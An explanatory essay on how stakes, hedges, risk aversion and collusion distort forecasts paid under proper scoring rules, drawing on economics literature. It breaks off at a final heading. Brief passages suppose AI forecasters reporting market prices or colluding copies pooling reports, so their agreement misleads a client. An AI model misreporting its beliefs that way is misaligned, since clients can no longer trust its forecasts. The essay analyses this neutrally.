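# Forecasters with hedged positions: does indifference to the outcome help or harm honest prediction?

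## What does it mean for a forecaster to be hedged?

A forecaster is hedged when its other holdings offset what it would gain or lose from the event it predicts. An investor who owns shares in a company and has also bet against them is hedged against the company's fortunes. So is an insurer that forecasts a flood after passing the flood risk on to somebody else. There is some reason to trust such a forecaster more, since someone who doesn't care whether the flood comes seems to have less reason to distort the odds. But a forecaster can also earn money for being accurate or when prices move, and a hedge can remove one of these three incentives while leaving or creating another.

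### One merger, four advisors

Suppose a client asks an advisor, human or AI, for the probability that a merger will close. A buyer has offered $50 a share in cash for the target company. Each share will be worth $50 if the merger closes and will drop back to $30 if it fails. The shares trade at $44 today because investors are unsure whether the merger will close.

In the first version of the story, the advisor owns 1,000 of the target's shares, which will be worth $50,000 or $30,000 depending on whether the merger happens. The $20,000 difference is the advisor's stake. A stake is any difference the event makes to the forecaster's wealth or goals, apart from what the forecaster earns for the forecast itself. It doesn't have to involve money, so an advisor that had campaigned for the merger would have one too.

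In the second version, the advisor owns the same shares but has also borrowed 1,000 more from a broker and sold them at $44. It will have to buy 1,000 shares later to give back. Any gain on the shares it owns will be cancelled by an equal loss on the shares it owes, so it ends up with $44,000 whether or not the merger closes. The short sale is a hedge, and the advisor is fully hedged because it ends up with the same amount in both outcomes. (Shorting 500 shares would have left a stake of $10,000.) Its holdings don't make it want the merger to close. They also give it no financial reason to get the probability right, since it ends up equally well off whether it forecasts 0.1 or 0.9.

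The third advisor owns nothing connected with the merger. Its client pays it a fee of up to $1,000, depending on how close its forecast was to what happened.

The fourth advisor owns options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell one at a fixed price. This advisor paid $8,000 for calls and puts on 1,000 shares, all at $40. The calls bring in $10,000 if the merger closes and the puts bring in the same amount if it fails, so the advisor is as indifferent between those two outcomes as the hedged shareholder. But if regulators are still deliberating when the options expire, and the shares still trade at $44, the options bring in only $4,000 and the advisor loses half its money. The advisor has a volatility exposure, which means it gains if the share price moves a lot in either direction and loses if the price moves little.

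| Advisor | Merger closes | Merger fails | Still undecided, shares at $44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 1,000 shares | $50,000 | $30,000 | $44,000 |
| Owns 1,000 shares, has shorted 1,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| Earns a fee for accuracy, has forecast 0.7 | $910 | $510 | nothing yet |
| Owns calls and puts at $40 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

Real advisors can be several of these at once. A bank might own the options and also earn the fee.

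### Paying for a probability

The $910 and $510 in the table come from a formula whose purpose is easier to see if we distinguish the forecaster's belief from its report. The belief, p, is the probability it actually assigns to the event, and the report, q, is the probability it states. The hedged shareholder has no incentive to make q match p. A scoring rule is meant to provide one by fixing in advance what the forecaster will earn for each combination of report and outcome.

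The idea comes from weather forecasting, where "hedging" still means reporting something other than one's belief, as in Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau would end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He proposed a score based on squared errors. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, this was the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general requirement in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) later described the problem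 as one of paying a weatherman so that he tells you his actual probabilities.

A rule that does this is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if no other report has a higher expected payment than reporting one's belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, describe a broad consensus across disciplines that rules for scoring probabilities should be proper. Public forecasting sites follow this consensus. Good Judgment Open uses Brier's score, and Metaculus uses one based on logarithms.

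Brier's idea is easiest to work with in the form that Armantier and Treich (2010) use in *Eliciting Beliefs*, known as the quadratic rule. It pays

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the event occurs, and
- 1 − q² if it does not.

A report of 0.7 therefore earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if the merger closes and 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if it fails. If the advisor believes the probability is 0.7, the expected payment for reporting it is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Other reports compare as follows:

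| Report | Payment if the merger closes | Payment if it fails | Expected payment with belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Multiplying out the two payments shows that, in general, the expected payment is g(p) − (q − p)², where g(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). The first term is the expected payment for an honest forecaster, and changing the report doesn't affect it. The second term is how much the forecaster expects to lose by misreporting, which is zero only when q = p.

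Without the squares, the rule would not reward honesty. A simpler rule that pays q if the event occurs and 1 − q if it does not also rewards being close, but an advisor with belief 0.7 expects 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming certainty, so it claims certainty. Jolliffe and Stephenson use this linear score as their example of an improper one, since the best report is always 0 or 1 unless the belief is exactly one half.

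The quadratic rule penalizes small departures only mildly, though. An advisor who believes 0.7 but reports 0.8 loses 0.01 on average, or $10 on a $1,000 fee, so even a weak outside reason to say 0.8 can be enough.

The advisor can also earn more under this rule by gathering information. Suppose it could call an antitrust lawyer, and the call would move its belief to either 0.95 or 0.45, with equal chances. Its expected score would rise from 0.79 to about 0.85, the average of g(0.95) and g(0.45). On a $1,000 fee, the call is worth $62.50 to the advisor, while the fully hedged shareholder would earn nothing from it. Information that could change the advisor's belief raises its expected score under any strictly proper rule, because the curve g is strictly convex (it always bends upward), so spreading a belief out towards 0 and 1 raises the average.

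McCarthy's letter addresses the separate question of how much a forecaster will spend on investigation. To get the weatherman to run exactly the experiments the client would choose, given the weatherman's costs and the client's profits, the client in effect has to sell him the business and add a fair side bet on the weather. The arrangement that gives the forecaster the strongest reason to investigate therefore also gives him a stake in the outcome.

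### The gap between the two payments

Even with no stake, the third advisor isn't neutral between the outcomes. Subtracting one payment from the other gives

[1 − (1 − q)²] − [1 − q²] = 2q − 1.

After reporting 0.7, the advisor earns 0.4 more if the merger closes than if it fails, or $400 on a $1,000 fee. After reporting 0.2, it earns 0.6 more if the merger fails. The two payments are equal only if the advisor reports 0.5. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls the difference between the two payments the "exposure" of the score.

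A cleverer rule would not get rid of it. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event, as Armantier and Treich set out, has the form

- g(q) + (1 − q)g′(q) if the event occurs, and
- g(q) − q g′(q) if it does not,

where g is again the honest forecaster's expected score and g′ is its slope. The difference between the two lines is just g′(q). For a strictly proper rule g is strictly convex, so its slope keeps rising as q rises, and it can be zero at one report at most. The client can choose which report that is, by adding a fixed bonus to one of the outcomes. It can't make the gap vanish everywhere, because then g would be flat and the payment would be the same whatever the advisor said. Paying for accuracy in this way therefore gives the forecaster a preference about the outcome, usually a small one, in the direction of its own report. An advisor that wants to be rid of this preference can hedge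 its score, just as the shareholder hedged its shares.

### Risk aversion

So far the advisor has cared only about its expected payment. Most people are risk-averse. An extra dollar matters less to them when they already have more, so they will accept less money on average to get a steadier amount.

Suppose the advisor has no money besides the fee and values money by its square root, so that $100 counts as 10 and $400 counts as 20. If its belief is 0.7, an honest report pays $910 or $510, which is worth 27.89 on average on the square-root scale. A report of 0.65 pays $877.50 or $577.50. That is $2.50 less on average, but the two amounts are closer together, and their average worth is 27.95. The advisor therefore does better by reporting 0.65, even though it has no stake and doesn't want to mislead anybody.

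Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that under any of the usual proper rules that treat "yes" and "no" alike, a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability nearer to one half than its belief, and a more risk-averse forecaster moves further towards one half. A forecaster whose belief is one half reports it accurately, because the payment is then the same whether or not the event happens. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, showed that as the payments shrink towards zero, the report approaches the belief, provided that the forecaster has no other stake in the event.

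### What honest reporting assumes

The standard argument that a proper scoring rule produces honest reports has four assumptions behind it:

- The forecaster has no stake in the event. Kadane and Winkler call this the no-stakes condition.
- It can't place side bets, meaning that no other decision open to it (buying shares or taking out insurance, for example) pays differently depending on the event.
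- It can't influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy listed this one explicitly in 1956, for the forecaster and the client both, and that most later work has kept it.
- It values the payment in proportion to its size, so that $200 is worth exactly twice as much to it as $100.

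Risk aversion breaks the last of these, and so can a badly written contract. MacKay stresses that a bonus has to be proportional to the score. If the client instead paid a flat $1,000 for any score of at least 0.95, an advisor with belief 0.7 could never collect by being honest, since a report of 0.7 scores at most 0.91. If it reported 0.8, it would collect whenever the merger closed. Prizes for the winner also reward misreporting. While leading a World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York with a few games to go, MacKay protected the lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than the calculations had given.

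The four assumptions are not equally important. If the forecaster values every extra dollar equally and can't influence the event, a stake in the outcome does not weaken the scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. If the shareholder in the first version is paid a fee under the quadratic rule, its report affects the fee but not whether it receives the $20,000, so 0.7 is still the best report. Kadane and Winkler found the same for all three elicitation methods they studied. The stake matters when the shareholder is also risk-averse, or when its report can affect the merger or the price at which it sells its shares.

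## What probability does a forecaster report when it has a stake or can hedge?

### A stake the forecaster has to keep

Suppose a client pays the shareholder from the merger story a fee of up to $1,000 under the quadratic rule, and its shares will be worth $50,000 if the merger succeeds or $30,000 if it fails. The stake doesn't affect the report if the shareholder values every dollar equally. But if it values money by its square root, an extra dollar matters more to it when the merger fails, and it can earn a larger fee in that case by reporting a lower probability of success. In effect, it gives up a little of its expected fee to insure its shares.

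To see how far it goes, write W₁ for its total wealth if the event occurs, W₀ for its total wealth if the event does not occur, and u′ for the value it puts on one more dollar. Under a proper scoring rule, raising the report slightly adds to the payment if the event occurs and takes away from it if not, in the ratio 1 − q to q. At the best report the expected gain and the expected loss balance:

p(1 − q) u′(W₁) = (1 − p) q u′(W₀),

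which rearranges to

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(W₁)/u′(W₀).

So the reported odds are the odds the forecaster believes, multiplied by what a dollar is worth to it if the event occurs relative to what a dollar is worth if it doesn't. If it values every dollar equally, the last factor is 1. For the square-root shareholder the factor is a little under 0.8. Here are its reports next to those of an equally risk-averse advisor with $40,000 in cash and no shares:

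| Belief | Report with $40,000 in cash | Report with 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Making the fee smaller does not help. Kadane and Winkler found that tiny payments bring the report close to the belief, but this holds only when the forecaster has no stake. Here the factor comes almost entirely from the gap between $50,000 and $30,000, so even with a fee of $10 the shareholder would still report 0.64 when it believes 0.7.

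Armantier and Treich proved more generally that, under any proper rule, a risk-averse forecaster reports a lower probability the more it gains from the event. If the stake is larger than the largest possible fee, the forecaster always reports less than it believes. A smaller stake has a more mixed effect, because risk aversion by itself moves reports towards one half, which can offset the effect of the stake. Under the quadratic rule, with a stake worth half the maximum fee, a forecaster reports accurately when its belief is 0.25, too high below that and too low above it. For beliefs under 0.25, its report is closer to its belief than it would be with no stake.

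The direction of this bias is probably the opposite of what a client would suspect. A client who learns that an advisor owns the target's shares will expect it to talk the merger up, and may mark the forecast down. But this advisor has already marked it down, so the client's correction makes the error worse. (All of this assumes that the report can't move the share price or the merger itself.)

Some forecasting markets give forecasters a stake in the outcome by design. Under a market scoring rule, forecasters report one after another, and each earns its own score but pays the previous forecaster's score. A forecaster who follows a report of 0.2 owes 0.36 if the event occurs and 0.96 if it doesn't, so it starts out 0.6 better off if the event occurs than if it doesn't.

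### When the forecaster can also bet

Now give the forecaster access to a market. For each dollar it bets on the event, it makes a profit of k if the event occurs and loses the dollar if not. It chooses the size of the bet and the report together. The condition for the best report is the same as before:

p(1 − q) u′(W₁) = (1 − p) q u′(W₀).

As long as the bet is partial, meaning that the forecaster bets something but could still bet more, the size of the bet has to satisfy a condition of its own:

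p k u′(W₁) = (1 − p) u′(W₀).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the belief, and it also removes everything to do with the forecaster's wealth and its attitude to risk. What remains is (1 − q)/k = q, or

q = 1/(1 + k).

A winning $1 bet returns 1 + k dollars, so a contract that pays $1 if the event occurs costs 1/(1 + k) dollars, which is the market price, π. Armantier and Treich's result therefore means that a risk-averse forecaster with a partial bet reports the market price, whatever it believes. An existing stake doesn't change the report either, because W₁ and W₀ cancel.

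Reporting under a scoring rule is a form of betting. Slightly raising a report of q gains 1 − q if the event happens for every q it loses if the event doesn't, the same trade-off as buying a contract at a price of q. If the report is above the market price, the forecaster can get the same exposure for less in the market, so it does better to lower its report and buy contracts.

Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and the market price is 0.5, as it would be if the target's shares traded at $40. On a $1,000 fee, an honest report with no bet pays $910 if the event happens and $510 if it doesn't. A report of 0.5 pays $750 either way. If the forecaster reports 0.5 and also buys 400 contracts at 50 cents each, it gains or loses $200 on them, for a total of $950 or $550. In both outcomes, that is $40 more than the honest report pays.

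The belief does affect how much the forecaster bets. For an advisor that has no money besides the fee and values money by its square root, the best choices at a price of 0.5 are:

| Belief | Report | Amount bet on the merger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | $288 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | $517 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | $662 |

A client would learn a good deal from seeing the bets, but the reports alone give a number the client could have looked up for free.

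A forecaster that wants no risk at all arrives at the same report more directly. If it reports 0.7 and then sells 400 contracts to cancel the gap between its two payments, it is left with 0.71 of the maximum fee in either outcome. If it reports 0.5, it gets 0.75 in either outcome without needing to hedge. In general, a forecaster that fully hedges its score under the quadratic rule locks in g(π) − (q − π)². This is the formula for an unhedged forecaster's expected payment, with the market price in place of the forecaster's belief, so the fee now rewards a report close to the market price.

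However, the report depends heavily on whether the forecaster can still adjust its hedge when it makes the report. Suppose the shareholder shorted its 1,000 shares at $40 last week and may not trade again. It has $40,000 in either outcome, like the advisor with cash in the first table, and with a belief of 0.7 it reports 0.70. The hedge has removed its stake in the outcome without changing its incentive to be accurate. If the same shareholder could still trade, it would report 0.5.

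The result also fails in some other cases:

- There may be no market in the event. The forecaster's report then depends on its belief, its stake and its risk aversion, as above.
- The forecaster may have bet as much as it can. Further betting is no longer an alternative to raising the report, so the report rises with the belief again. The bet now acts as a fixed stake, worth 1 + k times the limit. Something similar happens if the forecaster wants to bet against the event and the market doesn't allow it.
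- It may be risk-neutral. It then has no reason to even out its wealth, so it bets up to the limit and reports its belief.

An AI that tries to maximise its average score over many questions fits the risk-neutral case. If nothing else it does affects that score, it also has no side market, so its best report is its belief. An AI that manages a bankroll usually aims for long-run growth, which amounts to valuing money by its logarithm, a form of risk aversion. If its forecasting fees go into the same account as its trading profits, and it can trade on the events it forecasts, its best report is the market price, however small the fee. This is inferred from theory, not observed in any real system, but it suggests that a client should ask which account the forecasting fee goes into.

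### Dice in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009. They chose the city partly because the exchange rate let them offer sums large enough for risk aversion to matter. Their 301 subjects, all current or former university students, each considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice. The events had probabilities between 3% and 90%, which the experimenters could calculate, so they knew what an honest report would be.

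The subjects picked one of 149 rows in a table and never had to name a probability. Each row listed a payment if the event occurred and a payment if it did not. A quadratic rule set the payments, with a maximum of 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. At the end, the experimenters drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone for that event.

The experiment had seven treatments. Besides the control group, one group had payments ten times as high (the maximum slightly exceeded a graduate's average monthly starting salary), and another made the same choices for hypothetical money and received a flat fee. Two groups had a stake because they received a bonus if the event occurred. The last two could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event.

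For every treatment in the table below except the larger bonus, theory predicts a crossing point, a probability at which reports are accurate, with reports too high below it and too low above it. The table compares these crossing points with the ones Armantier and Treich estimated for the simplest events. It also gives the slope of the reports at that point, which would be 1 if reports were honest and 0 if they did not vary with the probability.

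| Treatment | Crossing point in theory | Estimated crossing point | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | none, always too low | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Bet at a price of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Bet at a price of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The bonuses lowered the reported probabilities, and the larger bonus generally lowered them more, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. With the smaller bonus, the crossing point moved about a quarter of the way from the control group's figure to 0.25. The bonuses mainly affected reports for likely events and made little difference for the least likely ones.

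Betting had a similar partial effect. With a price of 0.5, the slope fell from 0.74 to 0.54, though theory predicts a slope of zero for anyone making a partial bet. The crossing point is not very informative at this price, since theory puts it at 0.50 with or without the bet. With a price of 0.25, the crossing point moved about a third of the predicted distance. The subjects' bets also departed from the theory's recommendations. On average, they put some money on very unlikely events and held some back on very likely ones. Still, those who bet more on an event also distorted their report of it more, as one would expect if they were using the report to insure the bet.

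Some of the distortion in this experiment came from how events were described rather than from money. Armantier and Treich described some events simply ("the number is between 1 and 25") and others in a way that made the same probabilities harder to work out ("the sum is between 2 and 6"). Reports were further from the truth for the harder descriptions. The difference from the control group is therefore better evidence about the effect of stakes and hedges than the distance between reports and the true probabilities.

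Higher pay made the reports worse. The slope fell to 0.29 when payments were ten times as high and was 0.90 when they were hypothetical, although the hypothetical answers were noisier and contained more plain mistakes. The forecaster's fee was at most a few dollars in most treatments. Stakes outside the laboratory are likely to be far larger than anything a client pays for a prediction, according to the paper.

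### How obvious does the hedge have to be?

The effects may be weak because many people don't notice that a report can serve as insurance. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, looked for hedging in a version of the prisoner's dilemma and found none. A player who moved first could take a safe 10 points or cooperate, which earned 14 points if the second mover cooperated and 7 if not. Players also guessed how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate as second movers, and earned up to 15 points for accuracy. A cautious player could cooperate but guess pessimistically, so as to at least earn points for the guess if the second mover defected.

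The researchers compared this arrangement with one that paid for either the game or the guess, chosen at random, so earnings from one could never offset losses in the other. Players didn't cooperate more or guess more pessimistically when they could hedge. They didn't hedge even when the researchers presented the same payoffs as a financial investment. The researchers concluded that hedging was not a serious concern in experiments of this kind.

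In the final version, also titled *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) added a simpler game and qualified that conclusion. Two players each choose A or B and earn a prize if their choices match. Each also earns an equal prize for correctly guessing the other's choice. Choosing A and guessing B guarantees exactly one prize, while choosing and guessing A wins either two prizes or none. Players whose utility is the square root of their winnings should take the guarantee unless they are more than about 71% sure of the other player's choice.

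Here a sizable share of the players stated guesses that contradicted their own choices, and many explained their reasoning in a questionnaire afterwards. Others noticed that they could hedge but preferred to gamble. Some expected their partner to hedge and chose their own action in response, so the opportunity to hedge affected even people who did not use it. A few also behaved as if they were hedging under the random-payment arrangement, where it could not help them, because they liked knowing that they would be right in exactly one of the two tasks.

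Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem when the opportunity is transparent. But the simpler game also had stronger incentives to hedge, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether people hedged more because they saw the opportunity or because they had more to gain from it. The failure of the investment framing suggests that a hint alone is not enough to make people hedge. Professional traders, or software that computes its best action, would presumably not need the hint, so the full theoretical effect may predict their behaviour better than the students' behaviour does.

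### Forecasters who hedge one another

A forecaster doesn't need a market to hedge if it can find another forecaster who disagrees with it. Suppose a client pays two forecasters under the quadratic rule, and their beliefs are 0.6 and 0.9. If both report the average, 0.75, their combined score goes up by the same amount whether or not the event occurs:

| Reports | Combined score if the event occurs | Combined score if it does not |
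|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.84 + 0.99 = 1.830 | 0.64 + 0.19 = 0.830 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.9375 + 0.9375 = 1.875 | 0.4375 + 0.4375 = 0.875 |
| Gain | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The two forecasters share the gain equally if the one who believes the probability is 0.6 pays the other 0.075 when the event occurs and receives 0.225 when it doesn't. This is the same as selling 0.3 of a contract at a price of 0.75. They have in effect set up a small private market, and both report its price, 0.75, as their probability.

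Simon French described this effect for the quadratic rule and similar ones in the 1980s. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event has it. Whenever the members of a group disagree, some common report earns the group more in both outcomes than reporting their own beliefs would. It is the report where the slope g′ equals the average of the slopes at the members' beliefs. The slope is the difference between a forecaster's payments in the two outcomes, so the common report leaves the group's total difference unchanged and the gain is equal in both outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and their average. Two forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as two who believe 0.4 and 0.6.

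The forecasters may not know this is happening. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each person what an honest report would have earned, submits the average in everyone's name and keeps the difference. Its operator is guaranteed a profit without knowing anything about the event.

The main harm to the client is that the panel appears to agree. If the client only wanted the average, and used the quadratic rule, it still gets the right average at a somewhat higher cost. Otherwise it can no longer give more weight to the forecasters it trusts, or find out which of them is most accurate. It also can't reliably work out each forecaster's belief from the reports. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) consider three experts who believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and find that any common report between 0.546 and 0.637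 guarantees them a profit.

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that a strictly proper payment scheme could prevent this kind of collusion. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) came close to one in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*. Under their scheme, a group's total earnings depend only on the sum of its members' reports, and any change to that sum reduces those earnings in one of the two outcomes. The scheme works only if every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and the payments can become enormous. With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the client might owe around 10¹³ dollars. Dividing all the payments by a large number fixes that, but then a panel whose average is near 0.5 earns almost nothing whatever it reports.

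Neyman and Roughgarden solved the problem as Chun and Shachter had posed it. With two forecasters, their solution is to pay each one its own score minus the other's. Neither can affect the amount subtracted from its own score, so each still does best individually by reporting honestly. The two payments always add up to zero, so the pair can't raise their total by colluding. Larger panels need a more complicated formula that rewards each forecaster for its own accuracy and penalises it for the accuracy of the others' average forecast. This formula rules out guaranteed gains from collusion, but a group can still find reports that every member expects to be more profitable on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents strictly proper schemes that rule out these expected gains too.

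These schemes assume that each forecaster cares about its own payment. Suppose the two forecasters are copies of one AI that have read different documents and share a reward equal to the sum of their scores. They don't need side payments to make pooling worthwhile. If they can confer before they report, agreeing on 0.75 raises their shared reward by 0.045 whatever the outcome. This need not be dishonest, since each copy may change its belief after hearing the other's evidence. But a client that ran two copies to see whether they would agree learns nothing from their agreement.

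Neyman and Roughgarden's rule for two forecasters would make this worse. The shared reward would always be zero, so neither copy would have any reason to be accurate. If the copies can't communicate and each maximises the expected total, the ordinary quadratic rule does better, because a copy's report then affects only its own part of the total, and it does best by reporting what it believes.

### Contests with a single prize

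Many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever has the highest total score. Coming second earns nothing, so a contestant cares about its chance of coming first, not its expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two contestants who believe an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 0.95 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance.

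Contests that reward only the top finishers usually push forecasters to report probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A contestant who is well ahead has the opposite incentive. In Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, one contestant knows the true probability of every event, while the others know nothing and report 0.5 throughout. Monroe and colleagues proved that the informed contestant isn't honest even when there are many events, though forecasters have often assumed it would be. If the more likely outcome of each event has a probability of 0.9 and there are at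 least 32 events, the informed contestant does better by reporting 0.7 for each than by reporting anything very close to 0.9.

Against rivals who always report 0.5, a contestant who reports 0.9 every time wins as long as fewer than 30% of the events turn out the unlikely way. If it reports 0.7 instead, it wins as long as fewer than 40% do. Reporting 0.7 lowers its expected score but makes it more likely to win, because its lead is large enough that it can give some up. This is hedging in the forecasters' sense of protecting a position, and it moves the contestant's report towards its rivals' reports, much as the trader's report moved towards the market price.

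The advantage can be very small, however. With 32 events, the cautious reports cut the chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. A contestant with a reason to be honest, such as a reputation for good forecasts, might report honestly anyway.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants report roughly what they believe if each thinks its probability of winning is between 0.2 and 0.8, and if there is enough uncertainty about the events and the other contestant's reports. A slightly better score then raises the chance of winning by a roughly constant amount, so each contestant behaves almost as if it were paid its score in money. They expect this not to hold in a larger field, where a skilled contestant has to beat the best of many others, some of whom will have been lucky. That again favours more extreme reports.

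## Can honest forecasts be recovered when the forecaster's positions are unknown?

A client who knows a forecaster's stake and attitude to risk can correct the report for both. In the merger example, a client who knows about the 1,000 shares and how the shareholder values money can infer from a report of 0.64 that the shareholder's belief is 0.70. Outside the laboratory, clients usually can't make this correction because, as Armantier and Treich point out, they don't see the forecaster's stakes or opportunities to hedge. A forecaster who currently has no stake may also take out a hedge later.

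### What bets can't reveal

The difficulty extends beyond hidden shares. When people decide whether to accept a bet, they weigh each outcome by its probability multiplied by what money is worth to them in that outcome. An observer can infer this product from their choices, but not the two numbers separately.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband has been left paralysed by a disease and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about whether to buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. With the insurance, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think recovery is nine times as likely as not, a probability of 0.90.

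But she might value money more if he recovers. Write v₁ for the value of a dollar to her in that case and v₀ for its value if he stays paralysed. Her indifference then tells us only that

p × 10,000 × v₁ = (1 − p) × 90,000 × v₀.

Very different beliefs fit the same choice:

| Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he doesn't | Belief that fits her choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
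| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 81 | 0.10 |

Offering her more bets wouldn't reveal her belief. Suppose she thinks he will recover with probability p, and she values an amount of money x at u₁(x) if he recovers and u₀(x) if he doesn't. A second woman might put the probability at r and value the money at (p/r) × u₁(x) if he recovers and ((1 − p)/(1 − r)) × u₀(x) if he doesn't. Multiplying each of her probabilities by the matching valuation cancels r and gives the same products as for the first woman, so the two would make the same choice in every possible bet. A scoring rule is a menu of bets, so they would also give the same reports.

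This is the identification problem. Economists usually deal with it by assuming that money is worth the same in every outcome, as Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability does. The example goes back to letters between Savage and Robert Aumann. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The problem doesn't matter if we only want to predict which insurance the woman will buy, because every row of the table leads to the same predictions. It does matter if we want her belief for some other purpose, as a client who buys a forecast always does.

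Wanting an outcome doesn't cause the problem by itself. Even if the woman would be much happier with her husband recovered, her bets would still reveal her belief as long as an extra dollar were worth the same to her either way.

### Karni and Safra's impossibility result

Karni and Safra (1995), in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*, proved that knowing a forecaster's attitude to risk isn't enough to recover honest forecasts when the forecaster has a hidden financial stake. As Armantier and Treich summarise the result, an experimenter who can't observe the stakes can't elicit unbiased probabilities, even if the experimenter knows the forecaster's utility function and can run several experiments.

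Suppose the forecaster is risk-averse in such a way that each extra $20,000 halves the value of a further dollar to it, however rich it already is. Its 1,000 hidden shares make it $20,000 richer if the merger closes, so a further dollar is worth half as much to it in that case. If it believes the merger has a 0.7 probability of closing, its odds are 7 to 3, but it bets as if they were 7 to 6. In every bet on the merger, it behaves like a forecaster with no shares who believes the probability is 0.54. Even a client who knows about the halving may be unable to tell the two forecasters apart by their bets.

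Any remedy therefore has to bring in something besides further bets on the merger.

### Lottery tickets and coin tosses

The best-known remedy, which deals with risk aversion, is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.7 then earns a 91% chance of $1,000 if the merger closes and a 51% chance if it fails. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) describes a simple way to do this. The client draws a random number between the lowest and highest possible scores and pays the prize if the forecaster's score is at least as high as that number.

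Since the forecaster wins either the whole prize or nothing, it doesn't matter how it values amounts in between. It only wants the best chance of winning, which an honest report gives it. The square-root advisor who shaded a belief of 0.7 down to 0.65 for a money fee would now report 0.7. Schlag and van der Weele also proved that no scheme of fixed money payments can produce honest reports for every attitude to risk. The client knows neither the forecaster's belief nor its attitude to risk, and has only the outcome to base its payments on.

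Lottery tickets don't remove the effect of a stake, however. The shareholder still reports 0.64, because it is poorer if the merger fails and the $1,000 prize is then worth more to it. According to Armantier and Treich, tickets work in theory only if the stakes and any hedging profits are also paid in tickets. An experimenter can arrange that by making the bonus for an event an extra chance of winning the same prize, but a client can't do so for shares that pay out in dollars.

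It is also unclear whether tickets make people behave as if they were risk-neutral. Schlag and van der Weele cite a paper by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink that raises doubts about this, but also later experiments in which tickets moved behaviour towards risk neutrality.

An experimenter who controls both the forecasting fee and the other payment can also toss a coin and pay only one of them, as Blanco and colleagues did. In a game, the experimenter can give each player two partners and score the player's prediction against the partner they aren't playing for money. Armantier and Treich called these methods promising but mostly unproven. Neither method helps with an advisor's private portfolio, since a client can't cancel trades they don't know about.

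### Very large payments, or none

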